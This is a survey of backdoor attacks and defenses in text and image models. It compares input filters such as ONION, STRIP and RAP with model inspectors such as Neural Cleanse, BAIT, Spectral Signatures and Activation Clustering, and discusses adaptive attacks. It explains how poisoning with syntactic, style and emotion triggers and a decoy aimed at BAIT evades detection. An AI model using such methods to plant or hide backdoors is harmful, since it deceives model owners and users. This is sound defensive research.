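# Adaptive attacks in comparisons of input filters and model inspectors for backdoor defense

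## Backdoors, the two kinds of defense, and adaptive attacks

A backdoor is behavior hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be a word, phrase, sentence structure, writing style or image pattern. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers have proposed many defenses since the first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017, and two large families are input filters and model inspectors. Input filters examine or perturb the model's input and remove or reject whatever looks suspicious. Model inspectors examine the model's weights or internal activations, or search the model for a trigger. Which family works better in a test can depend on how much the attacker knew about the defense.

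### A backdoor in a movie-review classifier

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in a model small enough to follow from end to end. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word, and it classified movie reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 10,000 reviews from IMDB, half positive and half negative, and kept another 10,000 for testing.

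The attacker in their scenario wants negative reviews to be classified as positive, and holds a small part of the training data but does not know the network's design and cannot interfere with the training. The attacker first chooses a trigger sentence that could appear in almost any review. The shortest of the three they tried was "I watched this 3D movie"; the longest added friends, a cinema and a day of the week, for a total of fifteen words. The attacker inserts the sentence at a random place in some negative reviews, changes their labels to positive and adds them to the training set. Planting a backdoor by altering part of the training data in this way is called poisoning. The owner then trains the network as usual. Because the inserted sentence distinguishes the poisoned reviews from other negative ones, the network learns to associate it with the positive label. Afterwards, the attacker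 can add the sentence to any negative review, placing it where it reads naturally.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered, so 100 poisoned reviews in a training set of 10,000 is a rate of 1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Dai and Chen measured it on 300 test reviews carrying the trigger and averaged the results over five repetitions. At 1% poisoning, the fifteen-word trigger sentence had an ASR of 95.47%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It was 84.37% for this backdoored model and 84.50% for a model trained on untouched data. An owner who tests the classifier on held-out reviews is unlikely to notice a difference that small. Clean accuracy varied more than that among the backdoored models themselves, from 83.49% to 84.43%.

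The ASR depends on the poisoning rate and the trigger length, both of which the attacker chooses. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the five-word trigger succeeded 57.52% of the time and the fifteen-word trigger 78.44%. At rates of 2% and above, every trigger succeeded more than 96% of the time. The ASR is above zero even without a backdoor, because the clean classifier gets about 15% of reviews wrong and so labels some negative reviews positive. A defense that lowers the ASR to that baseline has removed the trigger's entire effect.

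Text triggers can be sentences, but *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) also covers rare words and infrequent syntactic structures. Attackers can also insert backdoors by routes other than contributed data. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) list six points of entry, including tampered code libraries, outsourced training and pretrained models that a victim downloads. The route matters to the defender because someone who downloads a finished model never sees the poisoned data and so cannot search it.

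### Filters and inspectors

STRIP, a widely used filter, runs the model on many strongly perturbed copies of each incoming input. The predictions vary across copies of an ordinary input but hardly change across copies of a triggered one, because the trigger still determines the output. STRIP therefore measures the randomness (entropy) of the predictions and flags the input if the entropy is below a threshold, which the defender can set from clean inputs alone. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes ONION, a filter for text, as deleting words whose removal lowers a sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model.

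A model inspector can work without receiving a triggered input. For each label, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to inputs from every other class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a label that needs a far smaller change than the rest is suspicious. Gao and colleagues also describe a design that trains a classifier of models. The defender builds some 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, records their responses to ten queries, and trains a second network to tell the two groups apart. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that the attention weights of backdoored transformers concentrate on trigger words, and used this to build a detector. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoor detection, treats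 weight analysis and trigger search as separate ways to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

Filters mostly run online, while the model is in service, and add a delay to each request. Inspectors mostly run offline; *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) places model inspection before deployment. However, a defender can also filter a training set before training, and some inspectors monitor activations during use.

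For anyone reading results, the unit on which a defense decides matters more than its timing. Take the review classifier again.

- A filter such as STRIP decides on one input. It passes or rejects each review that arrives, for as long as the classifier is in service, and its errors are triggered reviews let through and honest reviews turned away.
- Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, both of which use the model's internal activations, decide on one training sample. Run over the 10,000 training reviews, they should return the 100 poisoned ones, which the owner deletes before training again.
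- Neural Cleanse decides on a whole model. The owner gets one verdict, and a researcher who wants to score the method needs a collection of models, some clean and some backdoored.

A verdict on a whole model does not translate directly into an ASR, so the researcher has to add a rule, for instance that a rejected model does no harm and an accepted one keeps its full ASR. However, the owner has to inspect the model only once. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) consider this the attraction of model inspection, though they note that it often demands expertise and heavy computation.

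Published taxonomies classify these cases differently. Gao and colleagues class activation clustering as data inspection because it judges data, but it is a model inspector if defenses are sorted by where their evidence comes from. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 backdoor defenses, sorts them by input, feature and parameter space and puts Neural Cleanse in the input group, presumably because it reconstructs an input pattern. Qiu and colleagues call the same method model inspection. Two papers that report on "input defenses" may therefore have tested quite different methods.

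The three spaces are still useful because they identify where a backdoor can leave traces. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) defines a footprint as a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behavior. In the input, the footprint is how much the trigger changes it; in the features, it is whether triggered and clean samples separate inside the model; and in the parameters, it is whether a few neurons, channels or weights carry the backdoor. The paper also notes that an attack that evades a defense may still have left a footprint that the defense missed.

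### Static and adaptive attacks

Dai and Chen chose their trigger sentence without any particular defense in mind. If researchers used their attack to test a filter or an inspector, it would be a static attack, meaning one chosen without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense, within a stated threat model.

The standard account of adaptive attacks comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an unpoisoned model go wrong. In their account, the defender first specifies the defense completely. The attacker then studies it and builds an attack to exploit it, restricted only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defense afterwards, the attacker has to take the new version into account.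 Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. The analogy is good because, in both cases, tuning after the measurement invalidates the result.

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the review classifier example, the attacker wants negative reviews classified as positive, can add poisoned reviews but cannot alter the training process, and knows some of the data but nothing about the architecture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model should also assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. An attack that goes outside the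 stated threat model may be informative, but it does not break the defense, because the defense was only claimed to work within that model.

Adaptive backdoor attacks differ from adaptive attacks that use adversarial examples because the attacker has to act earlier. Someone crafting an adversarial example alters the input after the model has been trained. A poisoner has to commit to a trigger and a set of altered samples before training, and so has to anticipate a defense that will run later. How far that is possible depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who only contributes reviews can choose which reviews to poison and look for a trigger that reads naturally enough to pass a filter. An attacker who controls the training can also add a term to the training objective that penalizes the trace an inspector measures. Calling an attack "adaptive" therefore tells the reader little without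 specifying what access the attacker has.

Whether an attack is adaptive also depends on the defense it faces. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, two image attacks in the study by Tajalli and colleagues, were designed to reduce latent separability, the tendency of poisoned and clean samples to form separate clusters in a model's internal representations. They are adaptive against an inspector that relies on such clusters but, despite their names, static against a filter that doesn't use those representations.

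An adaptive attack may aim at the right target and still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own.

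A defense can also fail against an attack that wasn't adapted to it, and Qiu and colleagues treat that case separately. One of their examples is Neural Cleanse applied to a model with two labels, like the review classifier. The method flags a label if its smallest change is unusually far from the median, relative to the typical distance from the median. With two labels, both are equally far from the median, so the anomaly score is always about 0.67, well below the alarm threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-label model, backdoored or clean, and an attacker gains nothing by adapting to it.

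### Why a score depends on the attacker

ASR(*D*, *a*) is the attack success that remains when defense *D* faces attack *a*. An owner worried about a determined attacker cares about the largest value of ASR(*D*, *a*) over all attacks the threat model permits. A researcher can try only some of these attacks, and each measured value is at most that maximum. A low value may therefore mean a strong defense or a weak attack, and a reader can't tell which from the value alone. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack disproves a defender's claim, whereas the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

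In one of their cases, again from adversarial examples, a defense randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros before classification. Its developers attacked it by optimizing against a small set of fixed resizing patterns, and the model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense by optimizing over the whole distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to zero.

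Static attacks tend to make new defenses in particular look stronger than they are. Carlini and colleagues point out that people have tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, against existing defenses, so these attacks will quite likely do badly against a new defense for reasons that have little to do with its strength. They regard surviving non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient. A large minority of the backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed have not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

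All of this matters doubly in a comparison, where there are two defenses and therefore two attackers to account for. The question is whether filters or inspectors leave the attacker less success once each faces an attack designed around it, under the same stated limits. Four measurements bear on it:

| Remaining ASR | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Input filter** | *F*ₛ: the attacker ignored the filter | *F*ₐ: the attacker designed around the filter |
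| **Model inspector** | *I*ₛ: the attacker ignored the inspector | *I*ₐ: the attacker designed around the inspector |

A matched comparison sets *F*ₐ against *I*ₐ. A one-sided comparison takes unlike cells, say *F*ₐ and *I*ₛ, and simple algebra gives the size of the error:

*F*ₐ − *I*ₛ = (*F*ₐ − *I*ₐ) + (*I*ₐ − *I*ₛ)

The first bracket is the matched difference. The second is the inspector's adaptation gap, which is how much attack success after defense rises when the attacker switches from a static to an adaptive attack. The one-sided comparison counts this whole gap against the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter leaves an ASR of 40% against an attack designed to evade it, and an inspector leaves 5% against an attack that was not designed to evade it. The filter looks 35 points worse, but if an attack designed to evade the inspector would reach 60%, the filter is 20 points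 better when both defenses face adaptive attacks.

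## Input filters and the syntax and style triggers that pass them

The early attacks on text models inserted a word or a sentence without regard to the surrounding text, so the result read badly. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this flaw to filter inputs, and later attackers looked for triggers that avoid it.

### How ONION finds a trigger word

ONION relies on perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each word in view of the words before it. For a sentence of *n* words,

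perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. ONION works in four steps.

1. The language model GPT-2 computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole sentence.
2. For each position *i*, ONION deletes word *i* and computes the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains.
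3. The word's suspicion score is *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ. A large positive score means that the sentence is much more fluent without the word.
4. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold *t* and passes the rest to the classifier.

In the example sentence "The acting mn feels honest and warm", the trigger is "mn". The numbers below are invented, and *p*₀ is 400.

| Deleted word | Perplexity of the rest, *p*ᵢ | Suspicion score, *f*ᵢ |
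|---|---|---|
| The | 430 | −30 |
| acting | 455 | −55 |
| **mn** | **120** | **280** |
| feels | 420 | −20 |
| honest | 392 | 8 |
| and | 425 | −25 |
| warm | 385 | 15 |

With a threshold of 20, ONION deletes only "mn" and the backdoor stays inactive. With a threshold of 0, it also deletes "honest" and "warm", and the classifier receives "The acting feels and", which expresses no opinion. A defender with some clean text therefore sets the threshold as low as the classifier's accuracy allows. In real data, the scores of triggers and ordinary words overlap, so no threshold avoids all errors. In two examples from Qi and colleagues, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 and the ordinary word "soccer" scored 86.90.

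Across five insertion attacks, two kinds of classifier and three datasets, ONION lowered the ASR by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about 1 point. One of these attacks targeted BERT, a widely used pretrained text model, on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews. ONION deleted the trigger word from 690 of 912 triggered sentences, and the attack then succeeded on 18.12% of them. The trigger word remained in the other 222 sentences, and the attack succeeded on all of them, however many other words ONION had deleted. The defense therefore works only if the attack uses a trigger word and ONION finds it.

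### Filters that perturb the input

STRIP compares predictions across perturbed copies of an input, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. For text, it makes the copies by replacing a fixed percentage of the words. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that this works poorly when the attacker inserts a single trigger word. If STRIP replaces 40% of the words, each copy has a 40% chance of losing the trigger. The model classifies those copies by their content, so the predictions vary much as they would for a clean input.

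Their own filter, RAP, uses one fixed perturbation that leaves the text intact. It exploits the strength of the trigger. When Yang and colleagues put a trigger word into strings of random words, a backdoored model still gave the attacker's label 99.56% of the time. To build the filter, the defender picks a label to protect and a rare word *r*, and adjusts only the word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. The aim is that adding *r* to a clean input lowers the model's confidence in the protected label by a moderate amount, for instance 0.1. In service, RAP measures

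δ(*x*) = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* + *r*)

where *p* is the probability of the protected label. A clean input loses confidence, while a triggered one hardly changes, so RAP flags inputs with a small δ. It is an input filter because it judges one input at a time by perturbing it, although the defender needs access to the model's weights to build it.

RAP also takes little compute, with two predictions per input. STRIP makes one prediction for the original input and one for each copy. ONION calculates perplexity once for each word, so a long movie review takes more than 200 calculations.

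Yang and colleagues compared the three filters after setting each to reject about 1% of clean inputs. On IMDB reviews with a rare-word trigger, 3.88% of triggered inputs got past STRIP, 7.72% past ONION and 0.20% past RAP. With a fixed, natural-sounding sentence as the trigger, 27.78% got past STRIP, 99.23% past ONION and 1.35% past RAP. ONION failed on the sentence trigger because deleting one word from a fluent sentence barely changes the perplexity of the review. It also did badly on offensive tweets, where more than half of the inputs with a rare-word trigger got through. Swear words are rare too, so ONION deleted them, and the classifier then labeled the tweet inoffensive.

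These results cover only static attacks, none of which was designed with RAP in mind. The triggers were a rare word, a rare word planted by changing only its embedding, and a fixed sentence. Yang and colleagues describe two attacks that might do better, but leave both to future work. One would vary the trigger from input to input, though they argue that their analysis still applies. The other would train the model to be as stable on clean inputs as on triggered ones, which would remove the difference that RAP measures.

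### Triggers without a trigger word

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), from a group that overlaps heavily with the one that built ONION, uses sentence structure as the trigger. It describes structure by a template, the top two layers of a sentence's parse tree, and uses a paraphrasing model that can rewrite a sentence to fit any of twenty templates. The attacker chooses the template that is rarest in the training data, which for all three of the paper's datasets was a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The attacker discards paraphrases that repeat words or have a very high perplexity under GPT-2, gives the rest the target label, and adds them to the training data.

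ONION has no out-of-place word to delete when the trigger is a sentence's syntax. Removing "when" or the verb makes the sentence less fluent, so the words that carry the structure tend to have negative scores. Even if ONION removed an unusual word, most of the structure would remain. ONION lowered the attack's success rate on triggered SST-2 sentences given to BERT only from 98.18% to 98.02%. Across all datasets and models, the average drop was below 1.2 points and the largest was 5.21.

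Style can also serve as a trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a style-transfer model to rewrite sentences in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. In their attack, StyleBkd, the attacker first trains the victim model to tell original sentences from rewritten ones in each style, then picks the style it recognizes most accurately. On SST-2, accuracy was highest for the Bible style (94.69%) and lowest for tweets (78.43%). In the Bible style, a review that calls a film a stunning lyrical work becomes "This is a mighty work of the lord". During training, the attacker adds a second objective that makes the model identify poisoned samples, which strengthens its memory of the style. The attack therefore requires control over training, although removing the extra objective lowered the attack success rate on SST-2 by only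 about 2.5 points.

Both papers also include insertion attacks for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2 and the GPT-2 perplexity of the triggered sentences.

| Paper | Trigger | ASR before ONION | ASR after ONION | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Killer* | Rare word | 100% | 40.30% | 302.28 |
| | Inserted sentence | 100% | 81.31% | 249.19 |
| | Rare template | 98.18% | 98.02% | 186.72 |
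| *Mind the Style of Text!* | Rare word, with modified training | 100% | 24.56% | 441.2 |
| | Inserted sentence | 100% | 30.92% | 171.9 |
| | Bible style | 94.70% | 94.59% | 161.8 |

In *Hidden Killer*, ordinary SST-2 sentences had an average perplexity of 224.36, so the poisoned ones were more fluent than the real reviews. The perplexities are comparable only within a paper. The two inserted sentences were almost identical ("I watched this movie" and "I watch this movie"), yet their perplexities differ by 77 points, and the ASR after ONION differs by 50 points. One paper's result for ONION against a familiar attack is evidently a poor guide to another paper's result. ONION does almost nothing to the template or the style, so the results for those triggers hardly depend on such details.

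Bad paraphrasing can inflate the ASR of a paraphrased trigger. Researchers count a success when a negative review, once rewritten, is classified as positive. But if the rewriting made the review positive, the classifier was right and the backdoor may have played no part. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises this possibility for style transfer, and *Mind the Style of Text!* contains some evidence for it. In a separate experiment that used the same style-transfer model to fool unpoisoned classifiers, human judges found that only 49.5% of the successful rewrites had kept the original sentiment. That figure overstates the problem because the sample included only rewrites that had changed the prediction. Still, bad paraphrasing probably accounts for some of a style trigger's ASR, and readers can only tell how much if researchers also report how often a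 clean model makes the same "error".

### Fluency and rarity

These triggers have low perplexity, but they can still be rare in the data that the classifier handles. Perplexity measures how well a general language model predicts the text, not how common its structure or style is in that data. For example, an opening subordinate clause is good English, but that template accounted for 0.01% of the SST-2 training set, or about one sentence in 6,920.

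The rarity is deliberate because it helps the model learn the trigger. When *Hidden Killer* used the most common template instead, which covered 32.16% of the training sentences, the ASR on the validation data fell from 96.94% to 88.90%. Clean accuracy also fell, because many clean sentences matched the trigger template. StyleBkd shows the same pattern, with an ASR of 72.30% for tweets, the style that was hardest for the model to recognize.

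The owner of the training data can detect a rare syntactic template by parsing the sentences and counting the templates. *Hidden Killer* used a 20% poisoning rate for the BERT result above, which put nearly 1,400 sentences with the rare template into a training set that had about one, so an owner who counted could hardly miss them. Someone who only downloads the finished model can't do this, and a filter that rejected every unusual structure would also reject some honest writers' text. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes a trade-off for the attacker, in which distinctive styles may work better as triggers but are easier to spot as outliers. It also notes that text that looks natural by perplexity may be unnatural for its dataset.

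Human readers are a third kind of detector, and studies disagree on how well they do. In *Hidden Killer*, annotators looked for machine-altered sentences among 40 poisoned and 160 ordinary ones. Their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned sentences they found with the share of flagged sentences that were poisoned, was 9.90 out of 100 for the syntactic template and 72.50 for rare words. People did much better against the same kind of attack in You and Lowd's *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), where only 37.9% of the syntactically poisoned texts escaped detection. In one example, the attack turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there", which is grammatical but makes no sense as a review. You and Lowd also found that ParaScore, an automatic measure of paraphrase quality, gave its best score to the inserted-sentence attack,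 which people detected most easily.

### Whether these attacks are adaptive

*Hidden Killer* and StyleBkd are borderline cases of adaptive attacks. Their designers knew ONION well and chose triggers that violate its central assumption. *Hidden Killer* also screens its paraphrases with GPT-2, the language model that ONION uses. However, neither attack computes ONION's suspicion scores or searches for the trigger that minimizes them. The attackers chose *Hidden Killer*'s syntactic template for its rarity and StyleBkd's style for how well the victim model recognized it, in both cases to strengthen the backdoor.

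The distinction matters little in practice for ONION. The filter reduced the syntactic attack's success by 0.16 points on SST-2 with BERT, so an attacker who optimized against ONION directly could recover at most that much. It is reasonable to treat 98.02% as close to the success rate an adaptive attacker would reach against ONION. If the rare-word attack in the same experiment, at 40.30%, is taken as the static one, the adaptation gap is about 58 points.

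The same attack is static against STRIP, RAP or a paraphrasing defense. RAP adds a single word and leaves the structure in place, so the triggered input should remain stable and RAP should flag it. STRIP may replace the conjunction that holds the template together, in which case its copies would lose the trigger. These are predictions from how RAP and STRIP work, and they show why results on ONION don't justify the broad conclusion that input filters fail against syntactic triggers.

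How much training data the attacker can poison also limits what can be concluded from the 58 points. *Hidden Killer* poisoned 20% to 30% of the training data, whereas Dai and Chen's sentence trigger needed only 1%. In tests by You and Lowd, which allowed 5% and required each poisoned text to have a label that fits its content, the syntactic trigger reached an ASR of 80.6% and an inserted sentence reached 95.7%. A trigger that is harder to filter can therefore also be harder to plant, and an attacker who can alter very little data has to weigh the two.

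### Defenses that rewrite the sentence

When a trigger is spread across a whole sentence, a filter can try to rewrite the sentence. *Hidden Killer* includes two defenses of this kind. One is back-translation, which uses Google Translate to translate each input into Chinese and back to try to change its structure. It lowered the ASR of the syntactic attack on BERT only from 98.18% to 91.64% and cut clean accuracy by about 10 points. It halved the ASR of the rare-word attack.

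Syntactic alteration targets this trigger by paraphrasing every input into a plain subject-and-predicate sentence, the most common template in the data. The ASR fell to 61.97%, and clean accuracy fell by nearly 12 points, to 79.28%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy makes both defenses impractical. The remaining ASR is hard to interpret, because under the same defense the rare-word attack scored 58.27% and the inserted-sentence attack 66.37%, although neither depends on syntax. Some of what remains is probably damage from the paraphraser, which can make a negative review look positive even without a backdoor.

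Syntactic alteration was designed with knowledge of the attack. An attacker who expected this defense could use the most common template as the trigger, which, as noted above, still gave an ASR of 88.90%. The defense would then insert the trigger into every input it was meant to clean.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that changes an input's meaning while keeping its sentence structure. The filter keeps function words, punctuation and rare words, because a trigger is likely to be among them. It replaces the remaining words with words that the classifier associates with a different label, so a clean positive review should now be classified as negative. The filter flags an input if the classifier's prediction stays the same, with a probability above 0.9, in more than eight of ten random substitutions.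 The method resembles STRIP, but it chooses which words to replace so that a syntactic trigger survives.

On SST-2 with BERT, the method's F1 score was between 90.6 and 96.3 for five syntactic triggers. ONION scored between 3.8 and 15.9, back-translation (through French this time) between 0.6 and 15.8, and syntactic alteration between 30.0 and 60.8. This is by far the best result for a filter against syntactic triggers in these papers, but the filter also flagged clean sentences. Each test mixed 100 triggered sentences with 100 clean ones, and the reported precision and recall imply that the filter flagged roughly 7 to 14 of the clean ones. If only one input in a thousand carried a trigger, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Yang and colleagues held their filters to a false alarm rate of about 1%, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

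The attacks in these experiments were also older than the defense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the trigger is not confined to words that carry little meaning. A style trigger partly breaks that condition, because a style depends in part on the choice of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which the filter may replace. The filter that handles syntactic triggers best could therefore do worse on a biblical style, and an attacker who knew which filter was in use would choose a trigger it handles poorly.

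### Style triggers from 2022 onward

Style transfer quickly became a standard tool for attackers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) also used style-transfer models to produce triggered sentences. Large language models have since replaced these specialized models and write better paraphrases.

You and Lowd used one to make the trigger smaller. A full style such as the Bible's adds conspicuous vocabulary, so their attack uses a single attribute of a style, such as an informal tone with some slang. The example above becomes "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it." On SST-2 with 5% poisoning, this trigger had an ASR of 97.3%, and 64.3% of the poisoned texts escaped human detection. It beat the syntactic trigger on both measures, which suggests that an attacker doesn't always have to sacrifice effectiveness for subtlety.

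*TrapVLA* (2026) tested whether making ONION stricter would catch fluent triggers, using models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At a threshold of 0, ONION removed at least one trigger word from 4 of 148 triggered instructions (2.7%). At a threshold of −5, it also deletes words that make the sentence slightly more fluent. This raised the detection rate to 56.8%, but ONION then altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. No threshold removed a whole trigger. The test included only 37 clean instructions, but the failure is too large to be explained by a badly chosen threshold.

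The attack in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an emotional tone, such as anger or humility, as its trigger. The attacker supplies 1% of the fine-tuning data and has no control over training, a much weaker position than the 2021 attackers had. On Llama 2, an open language model, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on news classification both with and without ONION. ONION reduced the success rate of a comparison attack, which used two inserted words, from 96.70% to 25.75%. ONION's threshold was meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, so the filter was not unusually lenient.

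Liu and colleagues also rewrote triggered requests in a neutral tone while keeping their meaning. This reduced the ASR from between 93% and 99% to zero for all four kinds of emotion they tried. They ran this control to show that the emotion activated the backdoor, but it also suggests a defense. *Mind the Style of Text!* had already proposed restyling every input before classification and had warned of side effects. However, Liu and colleagues knew that emotion was the trigger when they rewrote the requests. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to neutralize every property that could serve as one, and back-translation shows how serious the drawbacks of even a general paraphrase can be.

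An emotional trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because people could discover the backdoor by accident. Adding capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji to ordinary requests activated it in 45.3% of cases, averaged over four models, and angry customers already write like that. ONION misses the trigger, even though a human reader would notice the tone at once.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six trigger styles, using text written by a language model, in an attack where the attacker supplies the finished model. When set to flag about 2% of clean instructions, ONION flagged more than 80% of instructions with a rare trigger word and none in the biblical style. It flagged 7% to 11% of instructions in an informal style, about the same rate as for instructions with an inserted sentence. A step-by-step,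 logically ordered style was the least conspicuous by perplexity, scoring 10.75 compared with 19.12 for clean instructions.

Wei and colleagues then tested BAIT, a model inspector that tries to reconstruct the text that a backdoored model has been trained to produce. BAIT doesn't examine the trigger, so a natural style doesn't help a backdoor evade it. BAIT recovered the attacker's text from 37 of 40 models backdoored with the step-by-step style, which ONION never flagged on the same instructions. Wei and colleagues had noticed that BAIT sometimes misidentifies harmless memorized text as a backdoor, so they trained their models to produce a harmless decoy. BAIT then succeeded on 13 of 40. The decoy is adaptive in the strict sense because they derived it from BAIT's errors, whereas the style triggers passed ONION without any such tailoring.

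## Activation inspection and poisoning that reduces latent separation

BAIT needs only the finished model. An owner who also has the training data can inspect the model by training it on that data, recording each sample's representation, and looking for samples that cluster apart from others with the same label. A sample's representation is the list of activations it produces in one chosen layer, usually near the output. Methods of this kind depend on latent separability, which is the separation between these clusters.

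### Why poisoned samples form their own cluster

A backdoored review classifier labels both genuine positive reviews and poisoned negative reviews as positive, but their activations differ because the poisoned reviews combine the features of a negative review with the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a defense based on this difference.

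There are two common explanations for why the gap is so wide. One is the strength of the trigger signal. A poisoned review contains plenty of evidence that it is negative, and the trigger has to outweigh all of it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training will tend to amplify the model's response to it. The other explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. "Trigger means positive" is a separate rule that has little to do with judging reviews, and two unrelated tasks have no reason to share a representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, treat these as complementary heuristics. (This is a different Qi from the one behind ONION.)

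*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that supports both. They added a trigger to 200 traffic-sign images from a single class, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them the target label. The trained model then assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the figure was 98.7%. The model evidently responded to the trigger largely regardless of the underlying image.

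Chen and colleagues emphasize the source class more, meaning the class the poisoned samples came from. In their tests, poisoned samples lay close to clean samples of that class. A working classifier must separate the source and target classes, so on this account the main task itself pushes the poisoned samples away from the target class.

The separation between poisoned and clean samples arises in the trained network and is hard to find in the raw data. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits and split each class into two clusters. Clustering the activations distinguished poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images.

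### Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, looks for the direction in which the representations vary most.

1. The owner trains a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, the owner records the representation *R*(*x*) of every training sample with that label and subtracts their average, *R̄*.
3. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the direction *v* along which these centered representations vary most.
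4. Each sample gets the outlier score τ(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average along *v*.
5. The owner deletes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and trains a new network from scratch.

The direction *v* is useful only if it points from the clean samples toward the poisoned ones. Suppose that a share ε of the samples with some label is poisoned and that the averages of the two groups lie a distance Δ apart. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

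Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages have to be about 8 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work with smaller gaps. Still, it shows two ways to escape: poison fewer samples, or bring the two averages closer together.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. The triggers were single pixels and small shapes. In the hardest case they report, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images labeled "bird", but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. The ASR for a network trained without poisoned images was 1.2%.

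Activation Clustering, from Chen and colleagues, begins in the same way but divides the samples into groups.

1. The owner trains a network and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample.
2. For each label, the owner compresses the activations to about ten dimensions.
3. The *k*-means algorithm splits them into two clusters.
4. The owner decides whether either cluster is poison.

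The last step is necessary because *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests. The owner can check whether one cluster is much smaller, since clean classes tended to split more evenly. The silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two clusters are, should be higher for a poisoned class. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the samples left out. The new model mostly assigns clean samples their existing label and poisoned samples the label of their source class.

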